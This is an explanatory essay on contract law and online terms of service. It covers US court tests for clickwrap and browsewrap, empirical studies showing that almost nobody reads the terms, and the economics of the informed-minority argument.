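# Terms of Service and the Moral Weight of Clicking "I Agree"

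## How a click becomes a contract

Terms of service, also called "terms of use" or "terms and conditions", are the rules that a company sets for people who use its website, app or other service. They usually cover payment, forbidden uses, the company's rights over users' data, the limits of its liability and how the two sides will settle disputes. Most people accept the terms with a click and never open them. Courts in the United States often enforce them anyway, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether courts should. They disagree about the legal question of when a click creates an obligation that a court will uphold, and about the moral question of whether an unread agreement gives the company any real claim on the person who clicked.

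### Offer, acceptance and outward conduct

Under American common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, a contract needs an offer, an acceptance, and consideration, which is something each side gives or promises in exchange. On a website, the company offers anyone the use of its service on its terms. The user accepts by doing whatever the offer names as acceptance, such as pressing a button. The two sides don't have to negotiate or sign anything.

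Under the objective theory of assent, whether a person has accepted a contract depends on what their words and conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to conclude, not on what they had in mind. American law students usually meet the theory in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case of 1954. Over drinks in a restaurant, Zehmer used the back of a bill to write out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that it had been a joke, but the court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take the paper seriously. The usual justification is that nobody could safely rely on an agreement if the other side could undo it by reporting a private reservation.

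Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a 1981 summary of American contract law that judges often follow, conduct counts as assent only if the person intends to engage in it and knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may infer assent from it. Anyone who presses a button on purpose meets the first condition. Whether she had reason to know that the company would take the press as agreement depends on what was on the screen.

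Besides the objective theory, contract law has a "duty to read". A person who signs a contract is bound by all of its terms, read or unread, barring fraud and a few other exceptions. The word "duty" is slightly misleading, since nobody can sue a customer for failing to read. The rule only removes "I didn't read it" as a defence.

Courts have extended the duty to read from signatures to clicks. Nancy Kim, a law professor who wrote a book on online contracts, objects to this in *The Wrap Contract Morass* (2015). She thinks the assumption that people read what they sign was already weak for paper contracts, is weaker when a tap on a phone triggers the duty, and collapses when a single click incorporates terms on linked pages, which in turn incorporate terms on further linked pages. She also sees a bias. Judges may overlook a customer's lack of any real chance to refuse because she would not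 have read the terms anyway, but they do not count that fact against the company that wrote them.

### Contracts that one side writes

Terms of service are a kind of standard-form contract, which one party writes in advance and uses unchanged with many others. If that party offers the form on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, lawyers call it a contract of adhesion, because the other side can only adhere to it. Boilerplate means the clauses that few people notice, which are nearly all of them except those on the price and the product.

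Two articles shaped the concept of adhesion in American law. Friedrich Kessler's "Contracts of Adhesion" (1943) defined it by unequal power. A strong enterprise uses standard terms on a weaker party who needs the goods and cannot shop around, either because the enterprise has a monopoly or because all its competitors use the same clauses. Todd Rakoff's 1983 article with the same main title focused on how the transaction works and listed seven features: the document is a printed form with many terms that clearly purports to be a contract; one party drafted it; the drafter makes such deals routinely; the drafter presents the terms as not open to discussion, except for a few items such as price; the other party signs it; the signer makes few such deals by comparison; and the signer's main obligation is to pay money.

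Rakoff's definition of a contract of adhesion doesn't require a monopoly, so a form can qualify even in a crowded market. The definition fits most online terms well if a click counts as a signature. Its last feature, that the signer's main obligation is to pay money, fits free services badly because their users provide data and attention and often pay nothing.

### Clickwrap, sign-in wrap and browsewrap

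Judges sort online terms by what the user has to do. With clickwrap, the user clicks a button or ticks a box that says she agrees. The dating site Millionaire Match, for example, told new members to review and agree to two documents and to check an "Agree" box, and it denied access to anyone who declined. A trial judge refused to enforce the terms because the site did not make users scroll through the text. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, reversed that decision (Goldman 2025, *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*).

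A sign-in wrap has no separate box to tick. The terms are linked near a button that has another purpose, and a notice states that pressing the button means agreeing to them. Uber's app once displayed "By creating an Uber account, you agree to the TERMS OF SERVICE & PRIVACY POLICY", with the links in blue and underlined. In 2017, a federal appeals court in New York held that this was enough to form a contract.

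Browsewrap goes further, treating use of a site as agreement to its terms. The terms of Rugs.com, an online carpet shop, stated that every visitor agreed to them, but visitors could see them only by following a link. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce them, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Arbitration in Rugs.com Case* presents the ruling as a routine application of settled law. Rugs.com also argued that the customers had agreed by pressing a "Join Now" button to get promotional emails. The court rejected that argument because nothing on the page explained that joining the mailing list meant accepting the terms.

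### From the software box to the two-part test

The modern case law starts with boxed software. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM, whose licence barred commercial use, and resold access to the listings over the internet. The trial judge found no contract, since the licence was inside the box and a buyer could not read it before paying. The Seventh Circuit reversed that ruling in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that such licences are enforceable unless their terms are objectionable on grounds that apply to contracts in general. He reasoned that a sale need not be complete at payment, and that a seller may propose that the buyer accept by using the product after a chance to read the terms. Zeidenberg had accepted in this way, because the program displayed the licence and would not run until he indicated acceptance. *ProCD v.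 Zeidenberg*, a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists the protections that made this fair: notice that a licence exists, an opportunity to review and reject it, and a refund.

Of these, the refund proved the easiest to lose. Kim describes a 2014 ruling on 23andMe, which sold DNA test kits for $99 and showed customers its terms only when they registered the kit. A customer who then refused the terms lost about $35 in fees and shipping, and after thirty days she could get no refund at all. The court still enforced the terms because customers had clicked "I ACCEPT THE TERMS OF SERVICE".

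*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) concerned a free program that Netscape, the browser company, offered through a "Download" button. The only reference to a licence was further down the page, where users had to scroll to find it. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, held that people who clicked the button had agreed only to the download. Unlike Zeidenberg, they did not have the licence terms in front of them when they clicked.

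Twenty years later, in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit condensed these cases into the test that its courts now use. Stephanie Hernandez and Erica Russell had sued over unwanted marketing calls and texts after visiting websites that offered free samples and gift cards. The companies replied that both women had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Each had clicked a large green "continue" button near a sentence in tiny grey type, which stated that the user accepted the site's terms, with "mandatory arbitration" among them, and its privacy policy. The links in that sentence were underlined but the same grey.

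Judge Paul Watford set out the rule. If the company cannot show that the user actually knew of the agreement, a contract exists only if

1. the website gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and
2. the user does something, for instance presses a button or ticks a box, that is an unambiguous sign of assent to them.

The sites failed on both counts. A reasonably prudent internet user would not have seen the notice or recognised the links, and users need not hover over plain text to find hidden links. A click "does not signify a user's agreement to anything" unless the user is told on the page that it will count as assent. Watford added that one sentence would have fixed this second defect: "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions."

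The companies also argued that their notice had mentioned arbitration by name. Watford found this irrelevant, because the dispute was over whether the women had agreed to any terms. The test settles only whether the user had reason to know that there was a contract to read. If she did, the duty to read binds her to the whole contract, including page forty, subject to the separate doctrines on unfair terms.

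Even so, the Ninth Circuit has applied the test strictly. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the majority refused to hold a fitness subscriber to terms linked on a series of sign-up screens. The court reached the same result for customers of a question-and-answer site in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025). Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting in *Chabolla*, predicted that minor differences between websites would now produce opposite results and that companies would have to guess which detail might make their terms unenforceable. Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases closely, thinks events have borne him out, and counted three more such appeals decided within ten days that August. In one of them, the link to the Lands' End terms was broken, so there was no contract. The Sixth Circuit, based in Ohio, instead uses four questions, which Goldman describes in *The Sixth Circuit Wades Into Online TOS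 Formation*. One is whether people expect that kind of interaction to come with contractual terms. Goldman finds the Sixth Circuit's standard for fonts and links looser than the Ninth Circuit's.

### The test in 2026

In *Garcia v. Roblox*, two parents and their daughter sued the online game platform over its collection of children's data, and the company won. When the family created an account in 2023, the line directly under the button began "By clicking Sign Up, you are agreeing to the Terms of Use" and went on to mention the arbitration clause. In February 2026 the Central District of California (2026), a federal trial court, held that this satisfied both parts of the test. The judge also considered it important that the parents had downloaded an app, since people who do so expect a continuing relationship and have more reason to expect terms. He accepted that the terms were a contract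 of adhesion, but this established only a low degree of procedural unfairness, and the family had not identified any clause that was unfair in substance. As a minor, the daughter had a right under California law to disown the contract, but the judge found that she had not effectively used it while she kept playing.

Caroline Wong, by contrast, kept her case in court. She gave the hair-removal company LaserAway her telephone number in an online questionnaire and pressed "GET MORE INFO". She sued because marketing texts kept coming after she asked for them to stop. According to National Law Review's *"GET MORE INFO" IS NOT AN AGREEMENT* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg found the notice readable and the page uncluttered, so LaserAway met the first part of the test. It failed the second because nothing connected the button with the terms. Two weeks later, another judge in the same district enforced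 the property site Redfin's terms against an account holder (Sandberg, *THE POWER OF CLICKING CONTINUE*, 2026).

The National Law Review describes two appeals from November 2026, one that failed on notice and one that failed on assent. In *Nader v. LendingTree*, which arose from a data breach, the notice on a loan-comparison site was in much smaller type than the text around it. Users saw it only after scrolling past a banner announcing "Good News! We've Found Matches For You!" and a bright green "Get My Quotes" box. In *Morrison v. Yippee Entertainment*, the Ninth Circuit had already said in a 2025 appeal that the notice was good, noting the bright blue link just above the "Start subscription" button. But the sentence read "By clicking below", and there were six clickable items below it, including Google's privacy policy. The judges held that the page had to identify the exact action that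 would count as agreement.

Both November rulings are unpublished, as are the Rugs.com and Millionaire Match decisions, so they do not bind later panels. *Garcia* and *Wong* are trial-court orders, which do not bind other judges. The binding law in the Ninth Circuit is in published opinions such as *Berman*, *Chabolla* and *Godun*, and the 2026 cases are best read as evidence of how judges apply those opinions.

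The name of a button separates Roblox's winning screen from Yippee's losing one. The Roblox parents probably knew and cared no more about the arbitration clause than Yippee's subscriber did. There is still a sensible case for such a fussy rule, because the company designs the page and can fix the wording at almost no cost, while the user cannot change it. But better wording shows only that the user was on notice, and does not make her any more likely to have read the terms.

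### Consent, promise and contract

Consenting, promising and entering a contract are different acts, though people tend to use the terms interchangeably when they describe what a user has done. Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise be a wrong, as when a homeowner lets a neighbour cross her garden. His crossing is then not trespass, and she takes on no duty by allowing it. A promise creates a duty that the promisor owes to the person who receives the promise. The Restatement defines a contract as a promise or set of promises that the law will enforce or recognise as a duty. Terms of service usually combine all three, in that the user lets the company store her messages, promises to pay every month, and accepts that a court may hold her to it.

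Some clauses don't need the user's agreement. Kim gives the example of a shop with a "no food or drinks" rule. The owner may eject a customer who breaks it, because the shop is his, but he cannot fine her unless she has agreed to fines. Similarly, a website can forbid copying of its own content under copyright law, but it needs the user's agreement to set a $5,000 penalty.

Consent, promise and contract can each occur without the others. The homeowner has consented but promised nothing. Someone who promises to help a friend move house has a duty that no court will enforce. Zehmer had a contract although, by his own account, he never meant to promise anything. A patient who promises, or even contracts, to have an operation on Friday breaks her word if she refuses that day, but the surgeon still may not operate without her consent. The order in *Garcia* therefore settles that the parents had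 a contract with Roblox, but not whether they consented in the sense that would make it right to hold them to the arbitration clause.

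## How many people read the terms, and why so few do

The judge in *Garcia* had to decide what information the Roblox sign-up screen gave the parents, and he could do that without knowing whether they had opened the terms. Researchers have tried to find out how often anyone does. To know what she is agreeing to, a user has to open the document, read it and understand it, and the knowledge is of little use unless she can act on it. Most people don't open it. *Even More Thank You Wanted To Know* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2024) reviews a book by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue on similar grounds that laws requiring firms to disclose information depend on too many things going right.

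### Opening the terms

Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor at New York University, has also produced much of the evidence on how often people open the terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009; final version 2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence, the contract that governs use of the program, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

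The 2009 draft covers 66 companies and describes the method in detail. A research firm had recruited 92,411 American households that agreed to install a program logging every web page they visited and how long they spent on it. Bakos and colleagues found the address of every licence on the companies' sites and looked for those addresses in the logs for January 2007. They left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" to the licence at checkout, so their figures measure how often people open terms that they are free to ignore.

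Many visitors to a software company's site have no plan to buy anything, so the researchers used three definitions of a shopping visit, each stricter than the last. The counts for companies that charged for their software were:

| Definition of a shopping visit | Visits | Visits in which the licence was opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| At least five pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
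| Checkout begun | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

With each person's visits over the month combined, the highest figure was 0.17%, or six of the 3,534 people who began a checkout. Visitors to sites offering free software opened the licence slightly more often, in 0.14% of visits.

A licence counted as opened if the shopper stayed on it for more than a second. Half of the shoppers who opened a retailer's licence left within 29 seconds, which is enough time to read about 120 words at an ordinary speed. The average licence had 2,277 words and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. The researchers also checked whether shoppers were learning about licences on 25 popular review and technology sites. In 148,552 sessions, they found three people who had looked at anything about licences, and one of those had opened a mock licence.

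The data are old and concern one product. Households that let a research firm log their browsing may also care less about terms than those that refused. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would be only one or two shoppers in a hundred.

People say they read terms far more often than browsing logs show. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of 147 students in which 60% claimed to skim or read parts of a standard-form contract before agreeing to it. In another survey, of 92 law students at Cornell, only 4% of those who bought online claimed to read such contracts "as a general matter". Even that is at least twenty times the rate in the browsing logs, although the law students and the people in the logs are hardly comparable.

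One possible explanation is that sellers hide their terms, but in one large study, presenting them more openly made almost no difference to how many shoppers looked. The American Law Institute's principles for software contracts recommended that sellers show the terms and ask for explicit agreement. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) tested the idea on 47,399 households visiting 81 software retailers. Shoppers were about 0.36 percent more likely to view a licence presented as clickwrap than one presented as browsewrap, a distinction that matters a great deal in court. Even if the figure means percentage points, the most favourable reading, that is fewer than four extra viewers per 1,000.

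### Reading what is on the screen

People move quickly past the terms even when the software displays them automatically. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, a post by a usability research firm, reports on about 2,500 people who had to pass through a licence screen while installing a large company's software. Half of them spent six seconds or less on it. The firm assumed that reading the full licence would take at least two minutes, and estimated that at most 8% of users could have read it all.

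*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on reading terms of service. The researchers asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network that they said the students' university was evaluating. They modelled its privacy policy and terms of service on those of LinkedIn and Facebook, and added clauses that any reader ought to notice. One required users to give NameDrop their first-born child, and bound users without children until 2050. Another let the company share users' data with third parties, including the US National Security Agency, with possible effects on jobs, loans and university places.

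74% of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. According to the abstract of *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), those who looked at it spent 73 seconds on average, when reading it would have taken about 30 minutes. The average for the terms of service was 51 seconds, when reading them would have taken 16 minutes. In an account for a general audience, Obar writes that 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the child clause. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* reports that nine students mentioned the clause. It also says that 98% "agreed" to it, which conflates the 93% who accepted the terms with the 98% who missed the clause.

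About 7% of the students therefore refused the terms, but no more than 2% identified the most outrageous clause, so most of the refusals must have had some other cause. The experiment is weakened by the fact that the students thought they were testing a site for their university and may have trusted it more than they would a stranger's site. No court would enforce the clause, so a student who noticed it could also have dismissed it as a joke. The reading times are harder to explain away, because nobody can read 4,000 words in 51 seconds.

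In 2022 Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch published a version of their study with 500 adults aged 50 and over. The terms required users to give up an organ, and 83% accepted them, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*. York University's news site YFile reports that 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and that those who opened the terms spent 81.4 seconds on them. The older group refused more often than the students had. It is hard to say how much of this was due to age, since the clause had also changed, but Bakos and colleagues also found that older shoppers were more likely to open a licence.

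### What people believe about terms

Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, asked people why they don't read the terms. In their first study, 182 undergraduates at a public university in the south-eastern United States looked at a printout of the iTunes terms and then answered questions about what they usually did with such agreements. The researchers classed 147 of them, about four in five, as non-readers. The most common reasons these students gave were that the agreements are too long, are all the same, leave no choice but to agree, and are unimportant or irrelevant, and that sellers are generally reputable. Plaut and Bartlett had also expected some people to say that courts would strike down any harsh term, but this was not one of the main reasons.

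In their second study, they tried to change these beliefs on a simulated music website, and reading increased. Shortening the agreement also improved comprehension and led more people to reject the terms. The researchers take this as evidence against a common view among legal scholars that people skip contracts because they cannot face the mental effort. If effort were the whole explanation, changing people's beliefs about the document should have made little difference.

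Customers of large online services are right that they can't negotiate, but terms differ and are sometimes relevant. Plaut and Bartlett mention the licence for McAfee's antivirus software, which once barred customers from publishing reviews of the product without the company's consent, a restriction few buyers would have guessed.

Obar thinks the design of sign-up pages encourages this indifference. He and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 513 students about NameDrop's front page, which had a large "Join" button and small links to the policies. (Obar calls this a clickwrap, though it is closer to what courts call a sign-in wrap.) One student wrote: "Because the print is so small, [I] assume it's not important." Others described skipping the policies as a habit or a cultural norm. Obar argues that companies profit from moving people past the policies and are training them not to look. The students' comments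 fit that account, but they can't show what the companies intended, and the survey didn't compare the page with a different design.

Most people also regard consent to boilerplate as less meaningful than consent to terms they have negotiated, even though they think of contracts in general as serious moral obligations (Wilkinson Ryan, 2023). Someone who clicks without reading may not feel careless, because to her it barely counts as making a contract.

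### What reading everything would cost

Length was among the students' main complaints. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* estimated how long it would take to read every policy. The estimate covers only privacy policies and assumes that a person reads each site's policy once a year.

1. The privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, one policy takes about 10 minutes.
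2. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, reported that the average American internet user visited 66 different sites a month at work and 119 at home. Fourteen sites appeared in both counts. Dividing these equally gives 59 at work and 112 at home.
3. Multiplying by 12 would count many sites more than once, because people go back to them. From Nielsen's weekly figures, McDonald and Cranor derived a correction of 0.66 for work and 0.74 for home. This gives 59 × 12 × 0.66 = 467 sites at work and 112 × 12 × 0.74 = 995 at home, or 1,462 a year.
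4. 1,462 sites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year.

That is 40 minutes a day. (The paper's discussion section gives 201 hours, but its inputs produce 244.) The paper estimates the cost at $3,534 per person per year, valuing time at work at twice the average wage and time at home at a quarter of it.

The third step is the weakest. It applies a correction for repeat visits, based on comparing weeks within a month, to months within a year, when people may return to the same sites more often than the correction allows for. Someone who visited only 300 new sites a year would need 50 hours to read their policies. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out terms of service and any time spent comparing companies' policies.

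NameDrop's two documents together ran to more than 12,000 words, which would take about 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure at $4.48 an hour in 2008, so the reading would have cost about $3.60 of the user's time.

That is not much money, but the expected benefit may be smaller still. Reading pays for itself only if

*p* × *s* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a bad clause will ever affect her, *s* is the chance that knowing about it would let her avoid it, *b* is the loss she would avoid and *c* is the cost of reading. Suppose a clause could cost her $500, there is a 1% chance of a dispute in which it matters, and there is a one-in-ten chance that she could find a similar service without it. The expected benefit is 500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 50 cents, and she would be spending $3.60 to get it. These numbers are invented, and for a mortgage, where *b*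 is huge, the answer could easily be the opposite. For most online services, though, not reading is a sensible decision, even if sellers get away with worse terms when everybody makes it.

Shoppers' behaviour is roughly in line with this. Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason for suspicion, and that shoppers with higher incomes opened licences more often. The researchers suggest that educated people find contracts easier to read, which would lower *c*.

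### Understanding the terms and acting on them

Even a user who reads every word may not understand what she has agreed to. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues note in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* that most privacy policies require a college reading level and an ability to decode legal jargon. In their earlier study, McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies and asked five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. The median time ranged from 18 to 26 minutes depending on the policy, about twice as long as they had allowed for reading a policy from start to finish.

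Plaut and Bartlett's second study suggests that shorter documents help. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz propose that sellers find out what their customers expect the contract to say. Sellers could then enforce a term that was worse than expected only if they put it in a standard warning box, with the terms that matter most to consumers at the top. Users would have to read only the terms in the box. But even a good warning can fail. In a research review described in Public Citizen's *Cass Sunstein et al.: Disclosure*, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman conclude that limited attention, motivated attention and poor judgement of probabilities can greatly weaken the effect of disclosure, and sometimes reverse it.

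A user who understands the terms may still have nothing useful to do about them. She can't edit them, and a rival service may have the same clause or lack her friends. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that software shoppers who read a licence were equally likely to buy whether it was balanced or one-sided. So few shoppers read licences, however, that the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The result also fits poorly with Plaut and Bartlett's finding that people rejected more agreements when these were short. Their participants lost nothing by turning down a simulated music site, whereas Marotta-Wurgler's shoppers might have wanted the software enough to accept a one-sided licence.

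## Whether a few careful readers protect everyone else

A buyer who never opens the terms may still get decent ones if enough other buyers read them. In the same way, someone who buys a kettle in the first shop she enters usually pays about the going rate, because other people compare shops and the owner wants their business too. The idea that a few careful readers force sellers to treat everybody well is called the informed-minority argument, and American lawyers have long used it to oppose the regulation of boilerplate.

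The classic statement of this argument is *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), by the economist Louis Wilde and Alan Schwartz, the law professor who later co-wrote the warning-box proposal. They thought lawmakers were wrong to ask whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well, because the deal she gets depends on the whole market. A seller in a mass market can't cheaply find out which customers compare offers, and drafting a separate contract for each kind would cost too much. A seller that wants the careful customers therefore has to offer everyone the terms those customers will accept.

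Judges have relied on the argument too. Bakos and colleagues cite *ProCD*, in which Judge Easterbrook wrote that "[c]ompetition among vendors, not judicial revision of a package's contents" protects consumers.

### How many readers it takes

Early supporters of the idea guessed how many careful consumers it would take. Senator Douglas, who led the effort in Congress to pass the law requiring lenders to disclose interest rates, thought that 10 percent of consumers could police a market if they paid attention to cost. A national commission estimated that between a third and a half needed to know the rates. Schwartz and Wilde complained that neither had justified the figure, and worked out their own condition.

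A simplified version needs three quantities. Let *m* be the seller's profit per buyer under fair terms, *c* the amount that a harsh clause saves it per buyer (not the cost of reading, as in the last section), and *i* the share of buyers who read the terms and leave if they find the clause. With *N* buyers, fair terms earn the seller *Nm*. With the harsh clause it keeps (1 − *i*)*N* buyers and earns *m* + *c* on each. Fair terms therefore pay when

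*m* ≥ (1 − *i*)(*m* + *c*)

Subtracting (1 − *i*)*m* from both sides gives *im* ≥ (1 − *i*)*c*, so the profit from the readers has to be at least as large as the saving on everybody else. Dividing by *ic* gives

*m*/*c* ≥ (1 − *i*)/*i*

Schwartz and Wilde's own example, about price, fits this condition. An electric clothes dryer costs a shop $200 to supply and sells for $400, and buyers would pay at most $500. A shop that raises its price to $500 makes an extra $100 on every customer who doesn't compare prices and loses its $200 profit on every customer who does. Here *m*/*c* is 2, so the market stays competitive if at least a third of buyers compare. In one survey they cite, 35% of people buying large appliances had visited two or more shops, which is just enough.

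Software licences are much harder to police. If two shoppers in 1,000 read them, the highest rate the browsing logs suggest, then (1 − *i*)/*i* is 0.998/0.002 = 499. The prospect of losing those readers' business would deter the seller only if it makes at least $499 of profit per buyer for each dollar that the clause saves.

Whether a few careful readers protect everyone else depends on the clause. Suppose a $50 program has 100,000 buyers, 200 of whom read the licence. Copying the program costs almost nothing, but a year of customer support costs the seller $10 per buyer, so *m* is $40. The $10 is based on Bakos and colleagues' estimate that support costs about 20% of the price. They also mention that a buyer-friendly clause on disputes might cost 0.1% of the price, or five cents.

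| Harsh clause | *c* | *m*/*c* | Profit with fair terms | Profit with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers must sue in the seller's home state | $0.05 | 800 | $4,000,000 | $3,996,990 |
| No support | $10 | 4 | $4,000,000 | $4,990,000 |

The seller would lose about $3,000 by requiring customers to bring disputes in its home courts, so the 200 customers who read the terms protect the 99,800 who don't. But the seller would gain $990,000 by dropping support, and 20,000 customers would have to read the terms to make that unprofitable.

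Whether a few readers can protect everyone else also depends on the seller's margin. If the seller made only $1 on each sale, *m*/*c* for the five-cent clause would be 20, and nearly 5% of buyers would have to read. This is a problem for the argument, because the price competition it relies on also tends to shrink margins, and a seller with thin margins loses little when a reader decides not to buy. Software is a favourable case because each extra copy costs little to supply.

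Another difficulty is that the condition is easiest to meet for clauses that save the seller very little, and many of those also cost the buyer very little. A reader who wants the program is unlikely to give it up over a clause that costs her five cents on average. Bakos and colleagues doubt that a seller would change even its disputes clause for fear of losing one buyer in a thousand. The argument works best for clauses that hurt buyers far more than they help the seller, such as McAfee's old ban on publishing reviews.

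### Rivals, sorting and taste

The formula assumes that readers who dislike a clause leave, but they will probably stay if every rival uses the same clause. If only one of the two readers in 1,000 leaves, the required ratio rises from 499 to 999. Marotta-Wurgler found that licence readers were equally likely to buy on balanced and on one-sided terms, which suggests that the share who leave may be even lower than half.

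A rival can gain by offering better terms only if buyers notice. Schwartz and Wilde describe this happening in the American car market. In the late 1950s, the standard warranty was written in fine print and legal language, and nobody told buyers what risks they were carrying. In the 1960s, manufacturers began to compete on warranty coverage. But companies would probably find it much harder to advertise an arbitration clause than a longer warranty.

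Schwartz and Wilde were less sure that comparison shoppers protect other buyers from bad terms than from high prices, since terms take more effort to compare and some people who hunt for a low price never look at them. They suggested that when nearly all sellers use a clause and it appears in obscure language and small print, a court or agency should presume that sellers are exploiting buyers' ignorance if more than about a third of the people who compare prices ignore terms. This would hold even if the market is competitive on price. So few people read software licences that the presumption would apply to many of them.

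The argument also assumes that sellers can't treat readers differently from other customers. Schwartz and Wilde use an example to show why a shop can't do so by letting customers sort themselves. Suppose half of a shop's 100 customers can tell good widgets from bad ones, and the shop stocks 50 of each at the same price. The 50 experts want good widgets, but the other 50 customers pick at random and take about 25 of the good ones, so the shop needs 75. If it stocks 75, the random pickers take more of them and it runs short again. Shops therefore tend to specialise in one quality and price it accordingly.

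This reasoning does not carry over well to websites, which can record who opens their terms and easily show different visitors different versions. Companies may not do this, but a shop in 1979 could hardly have tried. Even then, Schwartz and Wilde excluded sales such as new cars, where the dealer gets to know each customer.

Finally, careful readers protect other buyers only if both groups want the same terms. Schwartz and Wilde assumed they do because they knew of no evidence that careful shoppers preferred different terms. But people who read licences seem to be somewhat older and richer than other shoppers, and may not worry about the same clauses as a student on a tight budget.

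There is also a free-rider problem, since the more that careful readers protect everyone else, the less reason anyone has to read carefully. Schwartz and Wilde could answer this for prices, because some people enjoy shopping and will compare prices regardless, but few people enjoy reading licence agreements.

### Reputation and discretion

Defenders of unread terms can argue that reputation restrains sellers even without an informed minority. In February 2009 a consumer site reported that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage. Large news organisations picked up the story, and Facebook eventually backed down. Bakos and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of publicity requires very few people to read the terms. But it does little to restrain the hundreds of obscure software companies whose terms no newspaper would cover and hardly any shopper looks up on review sites.

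One-sided terms may even suit buyers. Bebchuk and Posner (2006) argue in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* that such terms can arise in competitive markets where buyers are fully informed, because courts can't observe everything that matters to a dispute. If a court can't tell a faulty kettle from one the customer dropped, a shop that promises refunds for faulty goods has to pay for both. If its terms rule out refunds, the shop can still refund honest customers, and it will if it cares about its reputation. Customers usually have less reputation at stake, so it makes sense to give the discretion to the firm.

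According to Johnston (2006), in *The Return of Bargain*, many firms let their staff give customers who complain more than the form promises, and forgive customers who break its rules, because they want to keep them. His examples include hospital bills, credit cards, mortgages and shops' returns policies. Firms can still enforce the strict terms against people who seem to be taking advantage. Johnston argues that a law requiring such generosity would leave both firms and customers worse off.

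This may well describe how a good hotel or bank treats its regulars. But a favour is worth less than a right, because it depends on the firm wanting to keep that customer and goes to people who complain, which takes time and some confidence. It also weakens the informed-minority argument, because a seller that can quietly placate the few who object has no need to improve the terms for everybody else. Johnston himself makes an exception for clauses about disputes. He writes that consumers have good reason not to learn about these, and he therefore thinks courts have been right to strike down terms that effectively remove every remedy.

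Cato Institute's *Consumer Protection without Law* adds that even a one-sided contract limits the business. The business may collect only the posted price, and a customer can recover anything it takes by fraud, because that right does not come from the contract. This is true, but the same terms may restrict where and how the customer can bring the claim.

### Whether competition improves terms

If competition improved terms, buyers should get better ones where sellers face more rivals. Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, tested this on 647 software licences from many parts of the industry. She found little evidence that sellers with market power, or with little competition, offered worse terms. That counts against Kessler's theory of adhesion, but it doesn't support the view that competition improves terms either. If buyers don't compare licences,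 the number of rivals a seller has makes little difference to its terms.

Still, although almost all of the 647 licences were harsher than the rules that apply when a contract doesn't cover a point, not all were as harsh as the law allows. About three quarters of the companies in the sample behind the support estimate promised free support, most commonly for a year. The worked example implies that such companies would drop it if they had only licence readers to consider, so they must have another reason to offer it. Support may be a selling point that buyers notice without opening the licence, or companies may fear complaints. NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, an interview about Marotta-Wurgler's research, gives a simpler explanation for small businesses, which is that their owners take some pride in what they do.

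Terms are worse where buyers don't look. Bakos and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 100 publishers of top-selling software on Amazon. Most offered express warranties on their websites but disclaimed them in their licences.

Terms did not improve with time either. Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor compared 264 software licences from 2003 with their 2010 versions, according to Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor on Changes in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*. In 39% of them at least one term had changed materially, and the average licence had become longer and more favourable to the seller. The figures are old and cover one industry, and changes in the law may explain part of the shift, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that careful readers push terms in buyers' favour.

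Sellers may not even know *c*. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler point out that a firm learns what a warranty costs only by offering one. A firm that disclaims all warranties saves money at first, but never finds out whether it could have afforded a fair one.

### Protection without consent

If the argument held in some market, and careful readers kept the terms at a level most buyers would accept, courts would have a good reason not to rewrite those terms. Banning a harsh clause could raise prices for buyers who would accept the clause for a lower price. Schwartz and Wilde don't claim much more than this, and they take no position on whether the results of competition are always fair.

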